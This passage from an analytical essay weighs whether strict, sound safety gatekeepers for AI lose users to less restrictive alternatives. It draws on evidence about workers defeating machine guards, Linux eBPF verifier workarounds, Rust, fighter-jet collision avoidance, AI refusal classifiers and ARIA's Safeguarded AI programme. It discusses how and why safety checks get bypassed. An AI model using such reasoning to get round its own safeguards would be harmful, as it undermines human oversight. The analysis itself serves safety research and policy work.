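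Leike reports that alignment training at OpenAI took about nine months for GPT-3, but that reusing data and code later cut this to three. Leike also warns that more capable models will eventually need different techniques. Similarly, a specification for an electricity grid might serve several generations of AI controllers, but an AI that managed a supply chain would need a new one.

This reply counters premise 1 only if the premise includes the work of verification, because sharing that work does not recover the behaviour that the predicate rejects. If a million cars share the proof behind the 86 m following distance, each car's share of the verification work is tiny, but none of them can use the gaps between 38 and 86 m. Amortisation therefore helps most when users would leave because of price or delay, and least when they would leave because the system does not do what they need.

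### Users who have reasons to stay

Premise 3 can fail if users want safety for their own sake. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the AI makes mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer AI. Competition between the firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety.

The model covers lower-impact errors, where the losses fall on the firms that use the AI. A firm has much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as the release of a pathogen. The main analysis also has only one provider, so a firm that finds the AI too restrictive cannot switch to a rival. The result gives good reason to expect demand for reliable AI, but little evidence of how many users would tolerate false rejections if a looser system were available.

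Some users have no competitors. Leike's example is an AI that does alignment research, since everyone can share the results. If the computing power for this research would normally cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next AI, a tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that to only 11 per cent. A research group could accept that and keep a very strict gatekeeper. Delay would still matter, because the research has to keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe.

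### One rule for every developer

A rule that binds all developers would make premise 2 false, because users could not choose a less strict system. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposed such legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The proposal would require developers of the most advanced AI to assess risks and admit outside testers, and would let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

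None of these measures requires a formal safety predicate, but a common rule could include one. A cautious developer would then lose fewer customers to domestic rivals. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal methods suit such agreements because any party can check a proof against a public specification without trusting the others. They compare this to nuclear treaties, several of which succeeded largely because each side could verify what the other was doing.

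A rule's effect also depends on whom it applies to. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model the creator of a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both invest in safety and share the revenue. A weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the creator can leave the safety work to the specialist.

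For example, in the simplest version of their model, suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, which the companies share equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Minimum safety required | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Specialist must deliver 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.84 |
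| Creator must deliver 1.2, specialist 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 6.36 |

When the rule applies only to the specialist, the creator's profit rises from 3 to 3.2 even though combined profit falls, so the creator has an incentive to stop investing. When both companies must meet a minimum, the product is safer than with no rule. If the creator's share of revenue also rose to 52 per cent, both companies would earn more than they did without rules. A law that required gatekeepers only in risky applications could have the same weakness if AI developers responded by making their models less safe.

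Common rules also have to become law. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US AI legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats took control of Congress in January. An American law would still leave users free to download models from abroad. Jensen and colleagues point out that countries may regulate too little to outcompete rivals.

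False rejections still matter even if common rules are possible. Christiano argued that the more people must give up for a safety measure, the harder it is to get everyone to accept it. A predicate that rejects much of what people want gives every government and company a reason to stay out of the agreement.

### A physical point of control

Some harms require equipment that is easier to control than software. A gatekeeper inside a DNA synthesis machine checks every order, whichever AI designed the sequence. Switching to an unguarded model does not help users if every machine rejects the same sequences. A physical control therefore also makes premise 2 false, without requiring every AI developer to cooperate.

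Omohundro gave this as a reason to build gatekeepers into infrastructure. Governments could regulate AI that needed trillion-dollar data centres, but small models that run on phones might also become capable of causing harm. Omohundro noted that existing synthesis machines let anyone make any sequence, so they would remain a way around the gatekeeper until replaced or upgraded. With the illustrative figures above, the gatekeeper would have to cover more than 98 per cent of use for the strict predicate to be the safer choice.

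Computer chips are another point of control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests easing export restrictions for chip makers that build in certified safety features, so that they profit from complying. Such controls work best for AI that needs many specialised chips in one place. They do little about a model that someone has already downloaded to a laptop, and a laptop may be enough for harms such as manipulation or malicious software.

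### Rules that face the same objection

The objection would also count against many safety rules widely regarded as successful. Aviation authorities require rigorous certification, which raises the cost of flying and can keep safe aircraft on the ground. Some travellers can drive instead, which is more dangerous per mile, and a death on the road counts as much as one in the air. All the premises except premise 3 clearly hold here, yet few people conclude that certification makes travel more dangerous.

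They are right not to, because a more dangerous alternative may be available without enough people using it. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence in each case. If a new requirement prevented very few crashes but raised fares so much that many families drove instead, the objection would succeed against that requirement, though not against certification in general.

The comparison is less reassuring for AI than for aviation. An airline cannot easily hide an uncertified airliner, and authorities can ground it, but a user who wants to avoid a gatekeeper can privately download a model and run it the same day.

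## Do people weaken, bypass or abandon over-restrictive checks?

The competitiveness objection is partly a claim that people may respond to a strict check by relaxing its rule (weakening), working around it (bypass) or moving to a system without it (abandonment). The evidence is strongest for bypass and comes mainly from factories, where safety specialists estimate that workers have disabled safeguards on more than a quarter of machines. In Linux, developers mostly complied with a strict check, with some difficulty, while its maintainers made it reject less. There is much less evidence of abandonment, partly because people who leave a system are hard to count.

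### Guards on industrial machines

A machine tool usually has a guard, such as a door, between the operator and the moving parts. An interlock prevents the machine from running while the door is open. It also blocks some safe movements, such as very slow ones that the operator can stop at once.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, 2006) investigated how often people in German metalworking firms disable protective devices on machines, and why. Their study for the German accident insurers began with a short questionnaire for inspectors, safety specialists and people on training courses. The 940 respondents estimated that almost 37 per cent of protective devices were permanently or temporarily out of action. Safety specialists employed by the firms put the share at just under a third. According to an English account from INRS, the French institute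 for occupational safety, experts considered 14 per cent of devices permanently out of action.

A second, longer questionnaire covered 202 machines on which an inspector had found a disabled device or a worker had pointed one out. Because every machine had a disabled device, the responses can help explain the practice but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

The 940 respondents most often cited time as the reason people disable devices. Of the answers they gave in their own words, 43 per cent concerned faster work, time pressure or higher output. Operators of the 202 machines also mentioned speed, and some wanted a better view of the work. In about 9 per cent of cases, they said the job was impossible with the device in place.

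Some guards left workers no safe way to do their jobs. Workers had disabled a device for automatic operation on 100 of the machines. Of these, 60 had no safe provision for the manual interventions that the work required, while the other 40 did. Elsewhere, the study puts the share of machines without a safe solution at only 30 to 40 per cent, so the exact figure is uncertain. A restricted view was the main complaint about machining centres (five of eight), and lost speed was the main complaint about computer-controlled lathes and milling machines (seven of twelve). People may therefore bypass a check even when it permits every necessary task, if the permitted way is slower or more awkward.

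When workers disabled a device for a particular task, they left it disabled for automatic operation in 69 per cent of cases, although they could have restored 90 per cent of the devices quickly. A guard that got in the way during one job was then missing during others, when it might have prevented an injury. The competitiveness objection depends on bypasses carrying over into riskier work like this.

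Workers may not notice the added danger. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), safety experts rated the hazard from the disabled devices at 4.23 on average, and operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, since an operator who has worked many times without an accident comes to regard the machine as harmless. Almost a third of operators considered the device an unnecessary nuisance.

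The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, but the disabled devices may not have caused all of them, and the study had no comparison group of machines with working guards. Inspectors were also more likely to notice a missing switch than a change in software. The study did not separate safe actions that a guard had blocked from dangerous ones that workers found convenient. It is good evidence that people bypass obstructive checks, but it does not measure how much of the bypassing results from false rejections.

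### What changed by 2022

A follow-up survey by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) suggests that the practice remained common. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 people, most of them safety professionals, answered between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had disabled safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, temporarily on 17.2 per cent and permanently on 10 per cent. Over ten years, 57.3 per cent of respondents saw a decline and 18.5 per cent an increase.

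The 27.2 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 37 per cent, because the earlier survey counted devices in metalworking and the later one counted machines in all sectors. In wood and metal firms, the later estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. Even that could be an improvement on 37 per cent of devices. If each machine had three devices and workers disabled each one independently with a probability of 15 per cent, about 39 per cent of machines would have at least one disabled device.

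In the survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said movable guards were frequently or permanently out of action, but only 14.9 per cent said the same of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. DGUV notes that people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. If that explains the difference, people bypass checks more often when the checks are more obstructive. But the two kinds of safeguard may also differ in how easy they are to disable, and the survey did not separate the two explanations.

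Troubleshooting most often led people to disable a safeguard (named by 63.3 per cent), followed by setting up machines (52.1 per cent) and repairs (51.1 per cent). These tasks often require someone to watch a machine move at close range, which a closed guard may prevent.

Half the respondents also knew of a case in which a superior knew about a disabled safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that it affected 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. Accidents caused by disabled safeguards had occurred in 36.8 per cent of the tolerant firms and 17.9 per cent of the others. These are correlations, and tolerant firms may be careless in other ways too. A manager who knowingly allows a bypass weakens the rule in practice, even if the written rule stays the same.

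EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate, based on the same survey, that tampering with protective devices causes about 10,000 injuries a year. Like the shares of disabled safeguards, this estimate rests on professional judgement. The survey recruited volunteers at trade fairs, at seminars and through online advertising, so people who cared about the problem may have been more likely to answer.

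### A standard that assesses the incentive

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024), the international standard for interlocks on guards, treats bypass as a design problem and has a chapter entitled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". ISO's final draft defines defeating an interlock as disabling or bypassing it in a reasonably foreseeable way, by hand or with readily available objects, with the result that someone uses the machine without the necessary protection or in a way its designer did not intend.

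Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from a company that makes interlocks, sets out the procedure in the standard's previous edition:

1. The designer applies the basic requirements for interlocks.
2. The designer asks whether anyone will foreseeably have a motive to defeat the interlock. If not, no further measures are necessary.
3. If there is a motive, the designer tries to remove or reduce it, for example by adding special operating modes for setting up, changing tools, finding faults or watching the process.
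4. If a motive remains, the designer makes the interlock harder to defeat.

The order matters because making an interlock harder to defeat does not remove the reason for defeating it. Fortress Safety warns that if designers concentrate on this, the problem "just moves elsewhere". ISO (2007) had already noted in an amendment that alternative operating modes could remove the temptation to defeat interlocks.

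IFA, the DGUV's research institute for occupational safety, developed the method for assessing workers' motive for defeating protective devices, according to its *MaSeM*. Someone who knows the machine records what a worker would gain by defeating each device during each task. Even a minor gain counts as an incentive. According to IFA's *A new app* (2018), a machine is "not safe" if a worker must defeat a device to do a necessary task, whatever its other ratings.

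Suppose an operator has to align a lathe's cutting tool but cannot see it through the closed guard. The interlock is a sound check against contact with moving parts, because it never lets the lathe run with the guard open. The lathe still fails the assessment, since the operator has to defeat the interlock to do the job. A designer could add a setting-up mode in which the lathe moves slowly with the guard open, and only while the operator holds down a button. If slow movement under these conditions is safe, the new rule is more precise without reducing protection; otherwise, the designer has weakened the rule.

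Extra modes also carry a risk, because workers may use them for ordinary production. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) therefore tells designers to make such misuse difficult or impossible. It also advises them to involve future operators when looking for incentives, and to learn from machines already in use.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial of a similar assessment at four companies. Safety staff chose from a list of 72 possible incentives and used them to estimate how likely workers were to bypass each safeguard during each task. Of 46 combinations of task and safeguard, the likelihood was rated high for 7 and low for only 2. One interlocked gate on a bag press was rated high for troubleshooting but moderate for normal operation. Designers need to know about this difference when they choose operating modes, and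 an average for the whole machine would not show it.

These were estimates of likelihood, so they do not show that the assessment reduces bypass. Better design may explain the decline that most DGUV respondents reported, but firms also faced stricter legal duties and received more training over the same period.

### The Linux verifier

Linux allows administrators to load small programs into its core, the kernel, to do jobs such as filtering network traffic. An error in one of them could crash the whole computer. Programs in a format called eBPF therefore have to pass a verifier, which rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, list six requirements. An eBPF program must:

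- use only memory that it is entitled to use;
- treat each piece of data as the correct type;
- release locks and other resources after using them;
- eventually stop;
- avoid undefined operations, such as dividing by zero;
- stay within the kernel's small stack, a fixed area of working memory.

The verifier follows the possible paths through a program. Their number can double with every branch, so twenty successive branches can produce about a million. To finish in reasonable time, the verifier limits how much it examines and rejects programs that exceed the limit, even safe ones.

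The verifier also loses information about the values it tracks. *Keel* (2026) attributes some false rejections to methods, such as interval analysis, that do not record how quantities relate to each other. Other false rejections occur because the verifier has a bug or the compiler produces code that the verifier was not designed to handle.

To see how developers responded, Jia and colleagues searched the records of three projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, for changes made to satisfy the verifier. They found 72 and confirmed that the original program had been safe every time. They sorted the changes as follows:

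| What developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplified a large program | 27 |
| Steered the compiler towards code the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Changed the program to help the verifier follow it | 15 |
| Avoided a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote a standard function | 1 |

The cases add up to 74, probably because Jia and colleagues also discuss two problems reported by other projects.

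BMC, one of those projects, speeds up a widely used data cache by answering some requests inside the kernel. Its design needed two programs, but its developers had to split them into seven to stay within the verifier's limits. Passing information between the seven programs made BMC slower and harder to maintain. The developers also had to reduce the size of the data it could handle, so the false rejections deprived users of some useful behaviour.

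In one case from Cilium, the compiler copied a memory address in a way that led the verifier to treat it as an ordinary number. The verifier then rejected the program for using that number as an address. The developers fixed this by writing a few lines in assembly language, which the compiler leaves alone. The original program was safe, and the new version was harder to read.

Error messages often give developers little help. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections (2026)* finds that the verifier may report an error far from the point where the program lost the proof it needed. The paper's tool, bpfix, uses the rejection log to locate that point.

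These changes are better described as compliance, although Jia and colleagues call them all workarounds, which makes bypass the closest of the three categories. Unlike disabling a guard, they leave a program that still has to pass the verifier, so users keep whatever protection it provides and developers bear the burden. This counts against the view that people will always escape a strict check.

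The study does not measure how often the verifier rejects safe programs, because its search covered only changes related to such rejections. It also misses developers who gave up, since an abandoned project leaves no successful workaround to find.

### More precise or less strict?

The verifier's maintainers have reduced its restrictions several times. A change makes the verifier more precise if it accepts more safe programs while still proving the same things about them. It makes the verifier less strict if accepted programs now carry a weaker assurance. Some changes did both:

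| Release | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.2 (2019) | Raised the maximum length of privileged users' programs from 4,096 instructions to a million, and let the verifier examine a million instructions | More precise about memory, less strict about running time |
| Linux 5.3 (2019) | Accepted loops that the verifier can follow to the end, instead of rejecting all loops | More precise |
| Linux 5.17 (2022) | Added a kernel function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times without the verifier following each repetition | More precise about memory, less strict about running time |

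None of these changes lets a program use memory that it should not. The effect on running time is less obvious. The rule requires a program to stop so that it cannot hang the kernel. A program that nests one 8-million-step loop inside another performs about 70 trillion repetitions, which take more than 19 hours at a billion a second. This program meets the written requirement because it eventually stops, but a kernel that waited for it would be useless until then.

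The larger limits have not ended false rejections. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the limit has risen since BMC's developers reached it, but argue that the underlying mismatch between the verifier and the programming language remains.

In a clearer case of weakening, the eBPF verifier is no longer expected to withstand attacks. According to Jia and colleagues, eBPF in practice no longer aims to run programs from unprivileged users. Administrators with full control of the computer install the programs, and the verifier's job is to catch their mistakes. That may suit Linux, but a gatekeeper for a powerful AI planner could not assume that it only has to catch honest mistakes.

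Attempts to make the verifier more precise, so that it rejects fewer safe programs, can also weaken its safety guarantee by accident. Two projects let a program come with a proof that it is safe, which a small checker in the kernel examines. *Keel* reports that such proofs have allowed thousands of safe programs that the verifier previously rejected. It also reports 13 previously unknown bugs, found while formalising the kernel's proof checkers, some of which could let unsafe programs through. For some proof steps, the checker accepted the stated conclusion without checking it.

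Jia and colleagues' Rex framework abandons the eBPF verifier. Programmers write their extensions in a restricted form of Rust, whose compiler checks many of the safety properties, and the kernel checks the rest as the program runs. Rex aims to meet the same six requirements, so it drops the verifier's check but keeps its purpose. In exchange, users have to trust the Rust compiler. Jia and colleagues expect eBPF and Rex to coexist. Rex is evidence that some experts want to leave the verifier, but not that most users have done so.

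### Cautious safeguards on AI models

AI companies also use deliberately cautious checks, though the examples below are not formally sound. They can show how developers and users respond to strictness, but not how well a formal guarantee would hold up.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that use a written set of principles to screen conversations for dangerous material, such as help with making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version resisted thousands of hours of expert attacks but refused too many harmless requests. Adding a revised version to a model raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for a later version.

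If the two figures are comparable, the rate fell from about 1 request in 260 to 1 in 2,000. The later system judges each answer along with the conversation that led to it, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic reported that protection remained strong, so the drop looks like greater precision rather than weakening. But the tests of the two versions differed, so it is hard to rule out some loss of strictness.

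Such averages can hide large differences between users. Suppose that 1 per cent of requests come from biologists and that only their requests are refused. An overall refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean that 5 per cent of the biologists' requests are refused. They would have a strong reason to use another model, while most other users would never notice the safeguard.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that send some requests flagged as risky to a weaker model. A user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This should give users less reason to leave, much as a backup controller is more useful than a simple stop. But the design choice alone doesn't show whether users stayed, complained or went elsewhere.

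Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, accepted a loss of capability in a competitive market rather than weaken a restriction. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. The loss may have been easier to accept because customers still got a much more capable model than the previous one.

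The hacking score does not measure how much legitimate work the model lost. Security specialists who test a company's network need some of the same skills as attackers. If many of them moved to other models, that would be abandonment, which a benchmark score cannot detect.

### Who controls the check?

The factory and Linux cases differ in who can switch the check off. A guard slows the machine operator, who can often disable it within minutes. eBPF developers usually write programs for other people's computers and have to support several versions of a kernel they do not control, so the practical way to get a program accepted is to rewrite it. This difference may explain why bypass was common in factories and compliance was common in Linux, but two cases are too few to establish it.

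The same difference exists between AI systems that a company hosts and models that users download and run themselves. Users of a hosted system have to comply, complain or leave, whereas people who run a model themselves choose which checks to keep. The evidence from factories is therefore probably more relevant to downloadable models, and the evidence from Linux is probably more relevant to hosted systems.

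In the earlier break-even calculation, the strict predicate lost its advantage when 2 per cent of users bypassed the AI gatekeeper. German safety specialists estimate a far higher bypass rate for machine guards. This comparison shows only that substantial bypass of an AI gatekeeper is plausible, because the 2 per cent came from invented figures and a disabled guard endangers mainly the people near one machine.

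There is little evidence that people abandon over-restrictive checks, beyond suggestive cases such as DALL·E 2 and its less restricted rivals. Linux provides some evidence against it. Developers could always write traditional kernel modules, which no verifier checks, yet Jia and colleagues describe eBPF as the de facto standard for kernel extensions.

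## Have sound but conservative checks won wide use?

Linux developers kept using a strict verifier that they could have avoided. Google now writes about as much of its own new Android code in Rust, whose compiler rejects some safe programs, as in C++, whose compilers let dangerous ones through. Air forces also want a system that can take control of a fighter jet from its pilot, but that system is not sound. A British programme set out to win the same acceptance for AI, but changed course before anyone could see whether it would succeed.

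### Rust's rule about references

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it isn't entitled to use. C and C++ leave this largely to the programmer, and attackers can exploit mistakes.

Rust's compiler enforces memory safety with a rule about references, which are values that hold the location of some data. A piece of data can have any number of read-only references or one reference that can change it, but not both at a time. Suppose a program holds a reference to the first item in a list and then adds an item. If the list outgrows its space, the program moves it elsewhere, and the old reference points to memory that may now hold something else. The rule prevents this because adding an item requires a reference that can change the list, which can't coexist with the reference to the first item.

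It also forbids some harmless programs. This one adds a point to each of two scores:

```
let mut scores = [10, 20, 30];
let a = &mut scores[0];
let b = &mut scores[1];
*a += 1;
*b += 1;
```

The symbol `&mut` creates a reference that can change data. Here `a` refers to the first score and `b` to the second, so neither can interfere with the other. The compiler still rejects the program because it does not work out which item each number in brackets picks, so it treats `a` and `b` as conflicting references to the whole array. Interval analysis similarly produces false rejections by discarding information that would have shown a program to be safe.

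### A marked exception

The usual remedy is `split_at_mut`, a function in Rust's standard library that divides an array in two and returns a reference to each part. The compiler cannot verify the dividing step either, so the function does it inside a block marked `unsafe`, which allows a few operations that Rust otherwise forbids, such as following an address that the compiler cannot check. The function first checks that the dividing point lies within the array, which ensures that the parts do not overlap. Any program can call it without an unsafe block of its own.

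A mistake in one unsafe block can corrupt memory that the rest of the program relies on, so the compiler's check is sound only if every unsafe block is correct. But reviewers know which lines they have to examine by hand.

In *Rust in Android*, a Google report, Vander Stoep (2025) says that only about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Vander Stoep considers a ban on these blocks unworkable, because an operating system has to control hardware and call code written in other languages. Rust without unsafe blocks would give a stronger guarantee, but nobody could write Android in it.

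### Accepting more programs

Rust's developers have also made the check more precise. Early versions of the compiler rejected this program:

```
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
println!("{}", first);
scores.push(40);
```

The program makes a list, takes a reference, `first`, to the first item, prints that item and then adds another. The old compiler treated `first` as in use until the end of the surrounding block of code, so it rejected the last line. Since the 2018 edition of the language, the compiler has treated a reference as finished after its last use, which here is the printing, so it accepts the program. It still rejects a version that prints `first` after adding the new item, because that version could read memory that the list no longer occupies.

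The change kept all of the protection, and the new checker also caught some unsafe programs that bugs in the old one had let through. The first example, with two scores in one array, still fails the check.

### What Google measured

Vander Stoep reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++.

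| Measure | Rust | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2 | about 1,000 in C and C++ |
| Revisions to a change of similar size | about 20% fewer | C++ |
| Time in code review | about 25% less | C++ |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | about a quarter as many | C++ |

A rollback withdraws a change that has already gone into the product, which usually means that something went wrong.

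One vulnerability is very little to base a rate on, and people have had longer to look for flaws in the C and C++ code. But even if the Rust code contained four more, its rate would be only a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. The single flaw was in unsafe code in an image library, and Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would also have stopped an attacker from exploiting it by turning the error into a crash.

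The exception has therefore let in fewer vulnerabilities than one might expect. If the roughly 200,000 lines in unsafe blocks had as many vulnerabilities per line as C and C++ code, they alone would have contained about 200. Vander Stoep is not certain why they have so many fewer, but suggests that reviewers look harder at them, that programmers wrap them in functions small enough to reason about, and that most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks.

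The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities across Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Rust may not account for the whole drop, since Android's programmers also write new code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too. But those languages don't give the low-level control that much of an operating system needs, so the practical alternative to Rust for that work was an unsafe language.

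The figures on speed are harder to interpret. They cover only the time after a programmer submits a change for review, so they leave out the time spent rewriting safe programs to satisfy the compiler, which is the most direct burden of false rejections. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but it did not assign the languages at random, and C++ changes may more often involve old and tangled code. Vander Stoep also suspects that growing expertise explains much of Rust's improvement in review time between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the first teams to adopt Rust lost more time than later ones.

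This evidence shows that a large company doing demanding commercial work can adopt a check that rejects some safe programs and then choose to use it more, though it doesn't prove that Rust made Google's programmers faster. Google has since extended its use of Rust to firmware, a driver in Android's Linux kernel, and the parts of its Chromium browser that read images and fonts from the web.

### A system that takes the controls

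Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn or lost their sense of which way is up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and gives control back to the pilot.

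Engineers had tried warnings first, but a warning can't help an unconscious pilot. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) attributed the warning systems' poor record mainly to nuisance warnings, which taught pilots to ignore the systems or switch them off. Some civilian pilots still do this. Flying magazine reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has warned pilots against silencing terrain alerts, a practice that contributed to fatal crashes, including one in Alaska in 2015.

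Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the requirements that guided Auto GCAS, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The order of the requirements determines what happens when they conflict. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that a system turns itself off if it cannot verify its readings of the aircraft's orientation, because a wrong reading might make it pull the aircraft into the ground. If it cannot establish that a collision is imminent, it does not intervene.

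Auto GCAS is not a formally sound predicate. A sound one would take over whenever it could not prove that the pilot still had a safe way out. Auto GCAS instead gives avoiding interference with the pilot priority over preventing every crash. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of past kinds of ground collision. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* states that preventing a nuisance warning has a higher priority than recovering the aircraft.

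### Measuring what pilots will tolerate

To find out when a takeover becomes a nuisance, the developers asked pilots to fly towards terrain under various conditions and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues call the result a nuisance budget, which is the time between when pilots stop considering a takeover premature and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would just clear the ground. The system has to act within that time.

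Earlier systems had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. If such a system acts at 300 m, an aircraft descending at 200 m/s is 1.5 seconds from impact, but one descending at 20 m/s has 15 seconds left, and its pilot would resent the interruption. With a limit in seconds, the system would act at the same time before impact in both cases.

A hard pull-up also reduces false alarms because it can start later. If an aircraft flies at a constant speed v in a dive at angle γ, and pulls up with n times the force of gravity g, the height it loses before it levels out is

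(v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

At 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive, this comes to about 134 m at 5 g and 513 m at 2 g. The aircraft loses 100 m of height a second, so the 2 g system would have to take over almost four seconds earlier. A stronger backup manoeuvre gives the pilot more freedom, just as better brakes allowed a shorter gap in the two-car example.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked that the manoeuvre resembled their own training, and that two arrows on the display converged as a takeover approached, though Lyons and colleagues worried that the arrows might tempt pilots to fly closer to the ground. Test pilots also know a system far better than most users do, so the interviews are only suggestive. But ordinary pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and if many did, it could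 save few lives.

### Twelve pilots

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest save at that point in July 2020. FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground in more than eight years of service.

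Eleven saves are too few to confirm the 98 per cent target, because a system that worked only nine times in ten would still have a 31 per cent chance of saving eleven aircraft in a row. The flight tests add some reassurance about reliability. Air Combat Command counts 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, but those tests covered situations the engineers had thought to set up.

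Getting the system into service took more than pilots' trust. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, notes that the US Air Force took nearly 30 years to adopt the technology after engineers had developed it, partly because early aircraft could not store enough terrain data. The expected savings finally persuaded the Pentagon. Air Combat Command cites an estimate that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 on replacement aircraft.

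Demand has since spread. After one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force's chief of staff for faster installation, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel will soon fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

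### The same idea in light aircraft

A high rate of protection is poor evidence that pilots will accept a system, as a version for small civilian aircraft shows. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 dangerous situations, and the system prevented a crash in 98.5 per cent of them. They also ran it on the recorded paths of more than 8,000 real flights. On over 30 per cent of those flights, it would have taken over unnecessarily at least once, especially near airports.

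*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports better results with NASA's software, with few nuisance takeovers on 53 test flights. The recorded flights are a better guide to everyday use, because there are far more of them and their pilots were not testing anything.

LeClair and colleagues note that civilian pilots often ignore or disable systems that raise too many false alarms, and conclude that a civilian version needs a lower nuisance rate than existing terrain warnings. One way to lower the rate is to give the system more escape routes. Light aircraft climb poorly but turn tightly, so the FAA VAIL Project's design can choose between a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. It can then wait to act until the last of the three is about to become impossible.

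### ARIA's attempt to test the idea on AI

Neither case involves a powerful AI planner. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was meant to supply evidence from such a case. Its original plan, as Ammann restates it, was to demonstrate that advanced AI could deliver economic value in business and safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. The plan directly addressed the competitiveness objection, because companies would have a commercial reason to adopt the gatekeeper before any law required it.

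The programme had three parts. One would develop mathematical tools. Another would give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning. In the third, companies and researchers would use the gatekeeper in products for fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director and the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the money was meant to fund, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

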